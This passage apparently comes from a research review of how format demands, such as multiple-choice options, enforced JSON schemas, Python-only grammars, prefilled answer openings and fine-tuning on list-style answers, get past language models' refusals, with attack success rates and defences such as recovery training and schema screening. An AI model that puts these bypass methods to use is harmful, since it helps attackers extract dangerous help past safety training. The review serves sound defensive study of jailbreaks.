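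Their measurements of Llama's internal activity are harder to assign to one side. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activity that is linked to refusal. Activity on the open questions that Llama usually refused had a similarity of about 0.11 to 0.12 with this direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was only about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. Epifantsev and colleagues interpret this to mean that the task of choosing a letter suppresses refusal. A supporter of the coverage view could reply that refusal never started, because the model had learned to refuse dangerous open questions but not dangerous multiple-choice ones.

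### Adding a way to refuse

Chen and colleagues tried adding a fifth option in which the model declines to answer. They left the four harmful options as they were and used the English version of the fifth format:

| Model | ASR with four harmful options (%) | ASR with an option to refuse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 1.3 |
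| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

Nobody had retrained these models, and the questions were still multiple choice. If the models had failed only because safety training never covered the format, one might expect them to keep failing. The competing view predicts the improvement, because the fifth option lets a refusal fit the format as well as a harmful answer does, which raises *r* in the earlier calculation. But the option also mentions refusing, which may itself prompt a model to refuse.

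A second intervention suggests that such reminders matter. When a system prompt told GPT-4o to put safety and ethics first, its rate fell from 34.3% to 1.3%, the same drop as with the refusal option, even though this prompt offered no formatted way to refuse. GPT-4o could therefore already refuse these questions by breaking the format, and a general instruction was enough to make it do so. The instruction may have given safety more weight against obedience, or it may have helped the model apply its training to an unfamiliar kind of request.

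The extra option to refuse hardly helped Llama 3.1 8B. The model used it on only 2% of the questions and refused in its own words on another 33%. Allowing refusal in a format helps little if the model has not learned to refuse within that format.

### Whether the best instruction followers fail most

If obedience were the main cause, attacks should succeed most often on the models that follow instructions best. Four of the models that Chen and colleagues tested also appear in *SWE-IF* (2025), which measures how well models follow instructions on coding tasks. The first column below is the average of each model's ten *SWE-IF* scores. The other columns show its highest attack success rate across the seven formats.

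| Model | Coding instructions followed (%) | Peak ASR, Chinese (%) | Peak ASR, English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.7 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 39.0 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 31.0 | 34.3 |

The relationship is the opposite of what the obedience view predicts. On the English questions, the models' ranking on one measure is the exact reverse of their ranking on the other, although the top two models are too close to separate on either measure.

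Other tests of instruction following also rank GPT-5 highly. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured its IFEval score at 95.9%. GPT-5 was also the most reliable of the 46 models they tested on groups of ten similar prompts, where a model passed a group only if it met the requirements of all ten. In *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests instructions that go against models' training habits, GPT-5 finished close behind the leader, o3. Following such instructions is similar to what a format attack exploits, since refusing is also a training habit.

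In *Inverse IFEval*, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the unusual instructions less well than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Flash was much easier to jailbreak with multiple-choice questions. Its jailbreak rate peaked at 82.7% in Chinese and 74.7% in English, at least twice Pro's peak rates.

These comparisons rule out a simple version of the obedience view, in which skill at following instructions decides how often a model fails. Obedience could still make a model less safe, since the models also differ in safety training and GPT-5 might have done better still with less format training. Weak safety training also explains much of Mistral 7B's peak of 94.0% on the Chinese questions, because the model answered 39.7% of them harmfully even in open form.

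Instruction-following scores are also an imperfect measure here, because almost any chat model can pick one of four options. A high score may be weak evidence about *k*, the strength of obedience, when the demand is easy to meet and the request is harmful.

### GPT-5 on questions that GPT-5 wrote

GPT-5's good record depended on the source of the questions. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 write 300 more questions each, all in Chinese. GPT-5's peak rate was 12.0% on Gemini's questions, 49.3% on Qwen's and 82.7% on its own. Claude Sonnet 4's rates rose in the same order, from 57.0% to 95.7% and 99.7%, which suggests that GPT-5's result was not just a weakness to questions in its own style.

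The formats and models were the same as before, so something about the new questions must explain why they worked so much better, rather than obedience to formats or missing coverage of formats. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models may write harder questions, but they also mention wording, directness and uncertainty about whether a question is harmful. If GPT-5's safety training mainly covered requests that look obviously harmful, that training would have a gap in content as well as in format.

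On questions GPT-5 had written itself, its failure rate rose from 5.3% in open form to 59.7% when the prompt included the four options, before it specified any form for the answer. The rate fell to 45.7% when the prompt also included an instruction to pick the most likely option, and rose to 82.7% only when it demanded an explanation as well. Obedience to a stated format can't explain the first and largest increase. A model that had learned to refuse requests for help, but not to avoid comparing harmful options, would behave roughly this way.

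Preferring one harmful option was enough for a GPT-5 response to count toward the 82.7%, so the figure does not mean that GPT-5 gave dangerous instructions that often. Chen and colleagues did not measure severe harm on the model-written questions. One of the GPT-5 failures they publish, with the details removed, concerns how to avoid giving someone a promised incentive, which is much less serious than the weapons questions in WMDP.

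### Harm inside code

A programming task can hide harm from a model even when the model has no format to obey. In *BreakFun*, Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025) asked models to predict the output of a short program. A class definition in the program acted as a schema for the model to fill in, and its field names steered the content towards a harmful goal. The attack succeeded 89% of the time on average across 13 models, with averages of about 98% for open models and 78% for commercial services. It succeeded 25% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant model.

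Removing the schema cut the rate from 94% to 35% on the three models used for this test. Keeping the structure but giving the fields neutral names cut it to 66%, so both the structure and the wording contributed. Either view could explain these figures, because the schema is both a format to follow and an unusual setting for a harmful request.

A second experiment separates the two better. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas gave the attack prompts to three small models acting as safety judges, whose only task was to label each prompt harmful or benign. They had no schema to fill in, yet they recognized only 50% to 70% of the prompts as harmful. The researchers then told the judges to copy out all the readable text first, outside the code, and assess it piece by piece:

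| Judge | Prompt as written (%) | Piece-by-piece check without copying (%) | Text copied out first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 70 | 77 | 100 |
| Ministral 8B | 50 | 61 | 91 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62 | 64 | 87 |

Most of the improvement came from copying the text out of the code. The judges recognized the harm in plain text but often missed it inside the structure, much as mismatched generalization would predict. After the change, they still passed at least 99% of ordinary requests and 88% to 97% of borderline but harmless ones, so they were not simply flagging everything. The researchers did not test harmless prompts with similarly large schemas, where false alarms seem most likely. They also limit their findings to tasks that simulate running code, so the attack is weak evidence about plain requests for JSON.

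### How far added safety data reaches

The coverage view is most convincing if adding refusals to the training data fixes the problem without making the model less obedient. In a small test, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 210 harmful questions in the fifth format, each paired with a refusal, and 210 harmless questions in the same format. On 60 new harmful questions, the attack success rate fell from 65.0% to zero. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. The harmless examples were essential, because an earlier attempt with only the harmful ones had taught the model to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too.

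The model learned to refuse harmful questions that required a given format, while still following that format for harmless ones. However, the pilot tested only one small model, and the test questions had the same format as the training questions. It shows that training can close a known gap, but not whether this behavior carries over to a format the model was not trained on.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt that safety training on some formats would carry over to others. The study examines prompts that break off partway so that the model will continue harmful text. After safety tuning on three kinds of unfinished prompt, most of the other kinds became more effective as attacks. The main exception was prompts based on structure. The tuning also helped more with complete prompts than with the unfinished ones it targeted. The paper concludes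 that the model had learned to recognize surface patterns instead of the underlying danger. If refusals in JSON or multiple-choice form transfer as poorly, developers will have to train on each format separately, and users can invent a new one in a single prompt.

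## The view that forced output, not learned obedience, is the weak point

On a third view, the weakness is in the software around the model, because a prefill or a constrained decoder can force text into an answer regardless of what the model has learned. If most attacks work this way, training models to be less obedient about formats would not stop them. But this view holds only if a small amount of forced text can undo safety training for the rest of the answer.

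### Safety training a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that it can, because safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. The probability of a harmful answer is a product of two factors:

*P(harmful answer) = P(harmful start) × P(harmful continuation, given that start)*

Training can make harmful help rare just by making the model less likely to start a harmful answer. In an invented example, a model starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts and continues 90% of those it starts, so it gives harmful help 0.09% of the time. A prefill supplies the start of the answer every time, which raises the rate to 90%.

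One of their experiments used base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training in refusing requests. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, and the base version of Gemma 7B did so for 85.4%. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Learned refusal can't explain that drop. The models were just continuing the text, and text that opens with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions.

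The researchers then compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

*D = Σ p(t) · log [p(t) / q(t)]*, summed over all tokens *t*

Here *p* is the safety-trained model's probability for a token and *q* is the base model's. The divergence was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller after that, when the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

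Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model anything beyond opening with a refusal. The example refusals it trains on don't begin with half a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful start, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

The chat version of Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers to the plain requests. It gave harmful answers 42% of the time when the first five tokens of one were already written, and 57% of the time when 40 tokens were, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the increase.

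Shallow safety training would also help to explain why prefix injection works, so this finding doesn't decide between force and obedience.

### Prefills on open-weight models

*ChatBug* (2024), a forerunner of today's prefill studies, showed that users could ignore the template separating their text from the model's and write into the model's part.

The largest test so far is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI. They tried 23 kinds of prefill on 50 models from six developers, using 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared five versions of every kind of prefill, and counted a kind as successful if any version worked. A version worked only if two automated judges both rated the answer as strongly helpful to an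 attacker. As a control, they sent each request 115 times without a prefill, to match the number of prefilled attempts.

Among the six large, recent models they highlight, the best single kind of prefill worked on 74% of requests with GLM-4.7 and on over 90% with DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and the standard version of Qwen3-Next. With all 23 kinds available, the rate approached 100% for these five. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next was the most resistant, at about 32% for the best single kind and 75% with all 23.

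These rates assume a persistent attacker, so they need to be compared with the rates for plain requests, which have no prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of plain requests at least once in 115 attempts, so prefills could add little. Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused plain requests far more consistently, so their failures are better evidence that prefills caused the harmful answers.

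The wording of the forced text also made a large difference. A generic promise to help worked on an average of 19.6% of requests across the six models, a promise that named the topic worked on 47.1%, and the most effective kind of prefill worked on 73.7%. Zhu and colleagues had already found that Gemma 2 often wrote an agreeable opening and then gave no real help. Safety training in newer models therefore seems to reach beyond the first few tokens, but not far enough to withstand a more convincing opening.

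Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family. Among the Qwen3-2507 reasoning models, the larger ones were easier to attack.

Reasoning before answering gave uneven protection. Struppek and colleagues usually placed the prefill at the start of the model's reasoning. In most of the reasoning models, a successful attack produced harmful instructions in the reasoning, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. They counted these cases as successes because the reasoning already contained the harmful details. GPT-OSS-120B was harder to attack this way. Attacks succeeded on 25% of requests even with every kind of prefill available, but on at least 99% when the prefill skipped the reasoning stage.

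Skipping that stage also made the model less capable. Its score on a mathematics test fell by 10 to 54 points from 96.2%, depending on the prefill. But an attacker who wants facts may not need much reasoning, and most of the harmful requests tested asked for general information. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct.

### How constrained decoding forces a format

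An attacker using a company's service may be unable to write the model's opening words, but many services accept a schema from the user and enforce it by constrained decoding. The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are valid. As the answer grows, it tracks its place in the grammar and updates the mask, the list of permitted tokens.

Suppose a user asks where to put a fern. The schema requires an object with one field, "light", whose value must be "sun" or "shade". The table follows the answer step by step, with invented probabilities and with each word or symbol treated as one token:

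| Text so far | Permitted next tokens | Model's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` | 1% | 100% |
| `{` | `"light"` | 60% | 100% |
| `{"light"` | `:` | 98% | 100% |
| `{"light":` | `"sun"` or `"shade"` | 5% or 45% | 10% or 90% |
| `{"light":"shade"` | `}` | 80% | 100% |
| `{"light":"shade"}` | end of answer | 70% | 100% |

The model's probabilities affected the result only at the fourth step, where it gave a higher probability to "shade" than to "sun". The other 50% of its probability there might have gone to "it depends", which the schema ruled out. The mask also kept the model from ending its answer before the object was complete.

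Constrained decoding differs slightly from perfect obedience. The always-obedient model in the earlier calculation kept the relative odds of whole answers that fit the format, whereas a decoder works one token at a time and checks only that some valid ending exists. Suppose the grammar permits only two starting tokens, X and Y. Without the constraint, the model starts with X 2% of the time, but only one in 100 of those answers fits the grammar. It starts with Y 1% of the time, and all of those answers fit. The obedient model would start with X about 2% of the time (0.0002 out of 0.0102), but the decoder picks X 67% of the time. Constrained decoding can therefore push a model into text that it would hardly ever have written, and safety training may not have covered such text.

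### Attacks through a schema

A schema can dictate the exact text of part of an answer, which has much the same effect as a prefill. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used such schemas against commercial services in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 1.2% with plain requests to 100% for GPT-4o, and from 17.5% to 95.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attack also worked on Llama 3.1 8B with two grammar programs and two systems for running the model, so a bug in one product can't explain its success.

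The two GPT-4o tests differed in their prompts as well as in whether text was forced. The attack's prompt was harmless, so a filter that read only prompts would have found nothing to block. About 94% of GPT-4o's replies to the plain requests were short stock refusals, which the researchers attribute to a filter outside the model. The 1.2% may therefore reflect that filter more than GPT-4o's own training, and the jump to 100% combines the effects of getting past the filter and forcing the model.

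In a case study of Phi-3.5-MoE, a smaller open model, the probability of a refusal was close to 100% for a plain request. An agreeable opening barely changed this, and a JSON format roughly halved it. Once the schema fixed part of the text, direct refusals disappeared, but harmless continuations were still likely, so blocking a refusal was not enough to produce harm in this model. Harmful continuations became the most probable only after the researchers added more attack text.

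When the researchers used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to check each schema for harmful content first, the basic attack's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 100% to 3.4%. Across three commercial models and five sets of requests, the average fell from 95.8% to 7.9%. A variant designed to evade such checks still succeeded 75.8% of the time against GPT-4o, even when a second copy of GPT-4o screened the prompt and schema together.

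### Ordinary code grammars

A grammar can weaken refusals even if it contains nothing harmful. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, asked ten models to write malicious programs and limited their output to valid Python. A normal refusal in English isn't valid Python, so the decoder blocked it. They sent the same 502 requests with the grammar off and on:

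| Models and measure | Grammar off (%) | Grammar on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Five models run locally: harmful answer | 54.9 | 81.8 |
| Five models run locally: code does what was asked | 36.6 | 54.6 |
| Five models on commercial services: harmful answer | 22.0 | 67.4 |
| Five models on commercial services: code does what was asked | 11.0 | 36.6 |

A language model scored both measures, and its labels matched human labels on 87% of a sample for the first and 85% for the second. The second measure is stricter and gives lower figures, but the grammar raised the figures for both.

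GPT-5 often refused within the grammar's rules by writing a Python statement that does nothing. On one of the two sets of requests, its rate of harmful answers rose from 32% to 55% under the ordinary grammar, and to 70% when the researchers also banned that statement. The further rise occurred because the new grammar removed GPT-5's usual way of refusing in code. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that forced output can matter separately from learned obedience.

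### The same format requested and enforced

To separate the effect of obedience from that of forced output, a researcher would run the same prompt, including the format demand, with and without the grammar. Zhang, Lu and Li's experiment comes close, but its runs without the grammar used the original requests, with no format demand added. Another run that told the model to output only code, without enforcing the grammar, would have shown how much of the rise obedience alone could produce.

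*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the effects of requesting JSON and enforcing it on accuracy. Requesting JSON from three models changed accuracy by amounts ranging from a gain of 5.7 percentage points to a loss of 3.4. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. This further loss could complicate a safety test, because a model that becomes less accurate may also give less useful harmful answers. The balance between the two effects may differ in other settings, since *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) cites a study that attributes most of the damage from format demands to the prompt instead of the decoder.

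*Repair, Not Improvement* also points out a flaw in the simplest version of the comparison. The study tests whether models correctly decline to use a tool. A decoder that allows only a single token limits both what the model can write and how much, and a model with no room to explain itself may decline less often for that reason alone. The study therefore uses the same prompt under three conditions: free output of up to 256 tokens, free output that stops after the first line, and a first line restricted to the permitted answers. The difference between the last two shows the effect of restricting the answers, separate from the effect of shortening the output.

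The same design could test harmful requests on two versions of a model, one with format training and one without. If forced output is the main problem, both versions should fail about equally often with the decoder on and seldom with it off. If the format-trained version fails much more often than the other with the decoder off, learned obedience matters too. Neither the prefill study nor the two grammar studies made this comparison.

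Forced output also can't explain why prefix injection worked on GPT-4 or why multiple-choice questions worked on DeepSeek-V3.2, because neither experiment used a prefill or a constrained decoder.

### Training a model to recover

If safety training is shallow, one answer is to deepen it. Qi and colleagues made 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the model learned to refuse straight away. Otherwise, the example began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal. To keep the model helpful, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers.

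This sharply reduced Llama 2's failures under prefills. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, repeated the method on Llama 3 8B, with similar results:

| Length of prefill | Llama 2 7B, before and after (%) | Llama 3 8B, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1 → 2.8 | – |
| 10 tokens | 51.5 → 2.9 | 81.5 → 0.6 |
| 20 tokens | 56.1 → 3.4 | 78.8 → 0.6 |
| 40 tokens | 57.0 → 4.5 | 68.5 → 0.6 |

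Llama 2 lost little general helpfulness, with its win rate against an older model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also helped against attacks that don't directly alter the model's answer. Automatically generated suffixes, which are strings of text added to a request, succeeded 18.4% of the time after the training, down from 36.5% on the same requests. That rate is still high, and Prateek Mittal, one of the paper's authors, said in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety training is necessary but not sufficient.

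Safety training can also reach deeper into an answer if developers introduce the examples in stages. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training lowered the probability of harmful tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer about 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO did. The models also withstood prefills better.

A fixed set of bad starts may not resemble the mistakes a model makes itself. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore collected bad starts from the model during reinforcement learning. A second model monitored the first model's reasoning and cut it off where it first became unsafe. Training then resumed from that point, and the model earned a reward if its final answer was safe. To discourage needless refusals, the model earned a reward on harmless requests only if it helped. On one set of jailbreaks, Qwen3-8B's share of safe answers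 rose from 56% to 95%, with no loss in mathematics performance.

Recovery was much weaker when the bad start was hard to recognize. The researchers tested two models on reasoning that made a harmful request look progressively less serious. After training, the models recovered in 23.5% and 37% of cases, compared with none before training and 2% and 10.5% with a method that used fixed bad starts. So recovery depends on detecting the harm as well as on practice in changing course. Struppek and colleagues' results fit this, since their most effective prefills were more elaborate than a simple promise to help.

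A model under constrained decoding faces a further obstacle, because even if it recovers, the schema may leave it nowhere to put a refusal. Safety training can still help if it covers harmless output in the required format. Zhang, Lu and Li trained models to prefer a refusal in English when they could write one, and otherwise to prefer harmless, unrelated code to malicious code. For comparison, they gave other copies of the models only refusals in English as the preferred answers. These are the attack success rates with the Python grammar on:

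| Model | Original (%) | After training on English refusals (%) | After training on harmless code as well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 83.1 | 77.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3 | 45.5 | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7 | 46.6 | 7.9 |

Training on English refusals hardly helped the model that specializes in code and only partly helped the other two, while training on harmless code helped all three. The harmless code training still worked when an automated attacker tightened the grammar over ten rounds to rule out the safe answers, and the attacker's success rate never exceeded 13%. After retraining, Qwen2.5 7B was safer with the grammar on than off, failing on 5.6% of requests instead of 22.6%.

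These results count against the strong version of the force view, in which nothing a model learns can withstand a forced format. They support the view that safety training has not covered enough formats. The decoder blocked the refusals the models had learned, but the models could learn other safe answers that it allowed. In this case, however, any harmless program would count as a safe answer. A schema that permits only harmful answers would defeat this training too.

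Circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when that activity turns harmful, gave partial protection in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*. They cut the success rate of the basic schema attack on Llama 3 8B from 84% to 32% on 50 requests. An attack that combined the schema with an optimized jailbreak prompt still succeeded on 78% of requests against the defended model.

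### What providers can limit

Providers can also reduce users' control over the output. This is simpler for prefills, since a service can reject any request that includes the start of the model's answer. But users would lose a convenient way to steer the model. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered prefilling for Claude for this reason, and in February 2026 Struppek and colleagues reported that several providers' interfaces supported it. Such a rule can't protect a model whose weights are public.

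Schemas are harder to withdraw because businesses rely on them. Zhang, Li and colleagues left Anthropic's models out of their tests because they found no schema-based decoding in the company's public interface. By February 2026, according to *ExtractBench* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered it. Each accepted only part of the standard schema language, and all three rejected one complicated schema for extracting data from résumés. Those limits apply to schema features, so they would not stop a simple schema containing harmful text. OpenAI and the hosting company Fireworks AI also let users supply whole grammars, which made the code attack possible on their services. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) adds that vendors differ in how strictly they enforce a schema, so a result from one service may not hold on another.

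Zhang, Li and colleagues reported their attack to OpenAI and Google in early 2025, but outsiders can't see what either company changed. The researchers suggest a refusal token that no schema can block. This would restore the model's ability to refuse, but the program reading the output would have to handle an answer that breaks its schema.

A provider can also check for harm partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that inserting a marker into a half-finished answer, the same one that normally opens the model's turn, produces a clear signal inside the model of whether the text is harmful. The signal was much less clear at the ordinary words of the answer, and it grew stronger as a harmful answer got longer. The provider can use this signal to stop a harmful answer whose opening the model did not choose.

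If a provider blocks prefills and allows refusals in every output schema, the prompt is the only place where attackers can demand a format. Format training could therefore matter most on services that take both measures.

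## Whether fine-tuning on formatted answers weakens refusals

The experiments closest to a direct test of format training use supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples with answers written as lists, poems or news stories. Their results are hard to interpret without a baseline, because fine-tuning on almost any harmless data can weaken refusals.

### The damage from ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this with Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday instructions and answers. They trained two models on each set for a single pass, as a customer adapting a model might, and then tested them on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5. These are the shares of answers that received a 5:

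| Model | Alpaca, before and after (%) | Dolly, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 → 31.8 | 4.5 → 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3 → 16.1 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

Nobody had chosen these examples to do harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with refusing. The second idea resembles competing objectives, but it concerns helpfulness in general rather than formats.

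The damage also depends on how the training is done. Llama 2 became less safe when each update changed the weights more or used fewer examples. The effect can be far larger than in the table. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on just 100 random Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate on the same benchmark rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. This full training also damaged the model more generally, cutting its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. When they instead used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, the attack success rate after training was only 2.4% and the MMLU score hardly changed. But with 5,000 examples, the attack success rate reached 44.8% even with LoRA.

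*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine random details such as the order of examples. The seed affected how unsafe the model appeared, as did the number of passes through the data, the dataset and the starting model.

Weaker refusals count as a format effect only if training on lists weakens them more than training on the same amount of ordinary data under the same settings, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

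### One hundred answers turned into lists

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, made that comparison on Llama 2 7B Chat, which gave no harmful answers to the 520 AdvBench requests before training. They trained separate copies on 100 examples each and repeated every run five times. GPT-3.5 scored the answers, and only the highest harm score counted as a success:

| The 100 training examples | ASR (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
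|---|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0 | 8.6 |
| Alpaca requests for lists | 39.4 | 7.0 |
| Alpaca mathematics questions | 56.3 | 10.0 |
| School mathematics problems from another set, GSM8K | 41.0 | 17.5 |
| Random Alpaca examples, answers rewritten as lists | 55.5 | 5.4 |
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 65.8 | 3.0 |

The rewritten answers isolate the effect of format much better than the rows for list requests and mathematics, where the questions also differ from those in the random examples. The researchers kept the same questions and changed only the layout of the answers, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The attack success rate more than quadrupled, from 13.0% to 55.5% in the paper's table, though its text calls this a doubling. The gap is several times the variation between runs, and the harmless lists weakened refusals nearly as much as 100 openly harmful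 examples did.

So the form of the training answers can matter a great deal, at least for an old 7-billion-parameter model. But the rewriting turned answers into lists whether or not the question had asked for one, so it taught the model to write lists rather than to follow format instructions. The test requests had no added format demand either. In the four-cell comparison set out earlier, this experiment measures the change on plain requests, *c − a*, and compares it with the change after ordinary training, but it doesn't measure *b* or *d*.

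The training in the list-requests row is closer to teaching a model to obey instructions, since those users asked for a list and got one. It weakened refusals less than training on the rewritten answers did, possibly because a model can learn to write a list when asked without changing how it answers everything else. The two datasets also contain different questions, which could also explain the gap.

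### Why a list might displace a refusal

He and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients. An example's gradient describes how its loss, a measure of how unlikely the model finds the answer, responds to small changes in the weights. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. If a harmless example has gradient *g₁* and a harmful answer has gradient *g₂*, one small training step on the harmless example changes the loss on the harmful one by roughly

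*fall in loss on the harmful answer ≈ η × (g₁ · g₂)*

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The dot product *g₁ · g₂* is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Training on a harmless example can therefore make a harmful answer more likely if training on that answer would change the weights in a similar way.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the average similarity to harmful examples was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and about −0.04 for random examples. These numbers are small, but their signs fit the theory. The researchers calculated the gradients from only the first ten tokens of each answer. A list of tips for saving money and a list of steps for committing fraud can open in the same way, while a refusal opens with an apology. Training on lists might replace "I'm sorry" with "1." as the usual first words. If safety training mainly affects the opening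 of an answer, as the prefill experiments suggest, starting with "1." would then have the same effect as a prefill.

Some of the study's other results fit the theory less well. Lists were five times as similar to harmful examples as GSM8K problems were, yet they did no more damage. The researchers also ranked all of Alpaca by similarity to harmful examples. Training on the 100 most similar examples gave an attack success rate of 46.6%, while training on the 100 least similar gave 53.1%, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The ranking predicted attack success only after they subtracted each example's similarity to refusals, which gave 66.5% for the top 100 and 3.8% for the bottom 100. An example's similarity to refusals seems to matter at least as much as its similarity to harmful examples.

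Training on very short answers can have a similar effect to training on lists. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, searched Alpaca and Dolly for examples with an unusually strong influence on training, and found that over 90% of them had very short answers. They then trained Llama 2 7B Chat on random examples grouped by answer length. Answers of fewer than four tokens sharply raised its harmfulness on the one category of requests they tested. Of the experiments in these studies, this comes closest to training on a word limit, although the researchers selected short answers and did not add an instruction to be brief. They attribute the damage to the importance of the first few tokens, which make up most of a four-token answer. The practical harm was limited because the model also became less useful. After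 training on one-token answers, it responded to a harmful question with a single word.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues wrote ten harmless examples and fine-tuned models on them. Some of the examples taught the models to start their answers with a fixed promise to obey. After several passes through the examples, the share of harmful answers rose from zero to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2. A program could check for such an opening, so in this respect the experiment is a trained version of prefix injection. But the other examples taught the models a new identity defined by total obedience, and the system prompt repeated that identity during the test. The models resisted the same system prompt before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning clearly caused the increase, but we can't tell from this result how much of it came from the opening phrase.

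### Style words in harmful requests

The list experiments changed how models answered, then tested them on plain harmful requests. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) also examined requests that ask for a particular form.

The researchers first tested models they had not trained. From seven jailbreak benchmarks, they collected 2,134 harmful requests containing words such as "create a list of" or "write an article". GPT-4o cut each request down to its core, using only words already in it, and the researchers gave both versions to 36 models. For 32 of the 36 models, the attack success rate was higher with the style words than without them. Mistral's models showed the largest increases. Llama and Gemma models showed small increases, and some became slightly safer.

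Deleting those words can remove more than style, though. "Give detailed instructions for" also asks for detail, and the bare phrase that remains may not look like a request at all. A model might respond to it with general remarks, which a judge would score as harmless. A second test added six fixed styles to 50 core phrases. These are the average increases in attack success rate over the 36 models:

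| Style added | Average increase (points) |
|---|---|
| List | 1.5 |
| Code function | 3.5 |
| Legal document | 5.1 |
| Poem | 10.2 |
| News story | 13.4 |
| Shakespearean English | 28.7 |

The low figure for lists suggests that turning a phrase into a proper request has little effect by itself. It also shows that asking for a list is a weak attack on most models as released. The legal style raised the rate in only 16 of the 36 models.

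To see why some models were more vulnerable, Xiao and colleagues looked at attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. They compared the average attention to the style words with the average attention to the rest of the request in 35 models, leaving out GPT-4o mini. Models that gave relatively more attention to the style words tended to show larger increases, with a rank correlation of 0.456 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). This correlation is moderate and doesn't show that attention causes the failures. It disappeared on two of the seven benchmarks, and researchers disagree about how far attention weights explain what a model does. Neither model size nor release date correlated significantly with the increase.

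A more direct clue came from the OLMo models, whose training data are public. Style phrases that led to successful attacks shared more word pairs with the instruction-tuning data than phrases that did not. If a model is easier to jailbreak with a style that resembles its training data, then training it on a style should make attacks in that style more likely to succeed.

### Training and testing on the same style

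Xiao and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions and wrote several versions of each: the original, one with the style words removed, and others with a request for a list or a poem at the start or end. They had GPT-4o answer every version, then trained copies of Llama on each style, alone or mixed with the style-free version, and tested every copy on harmful requests in all the styles.

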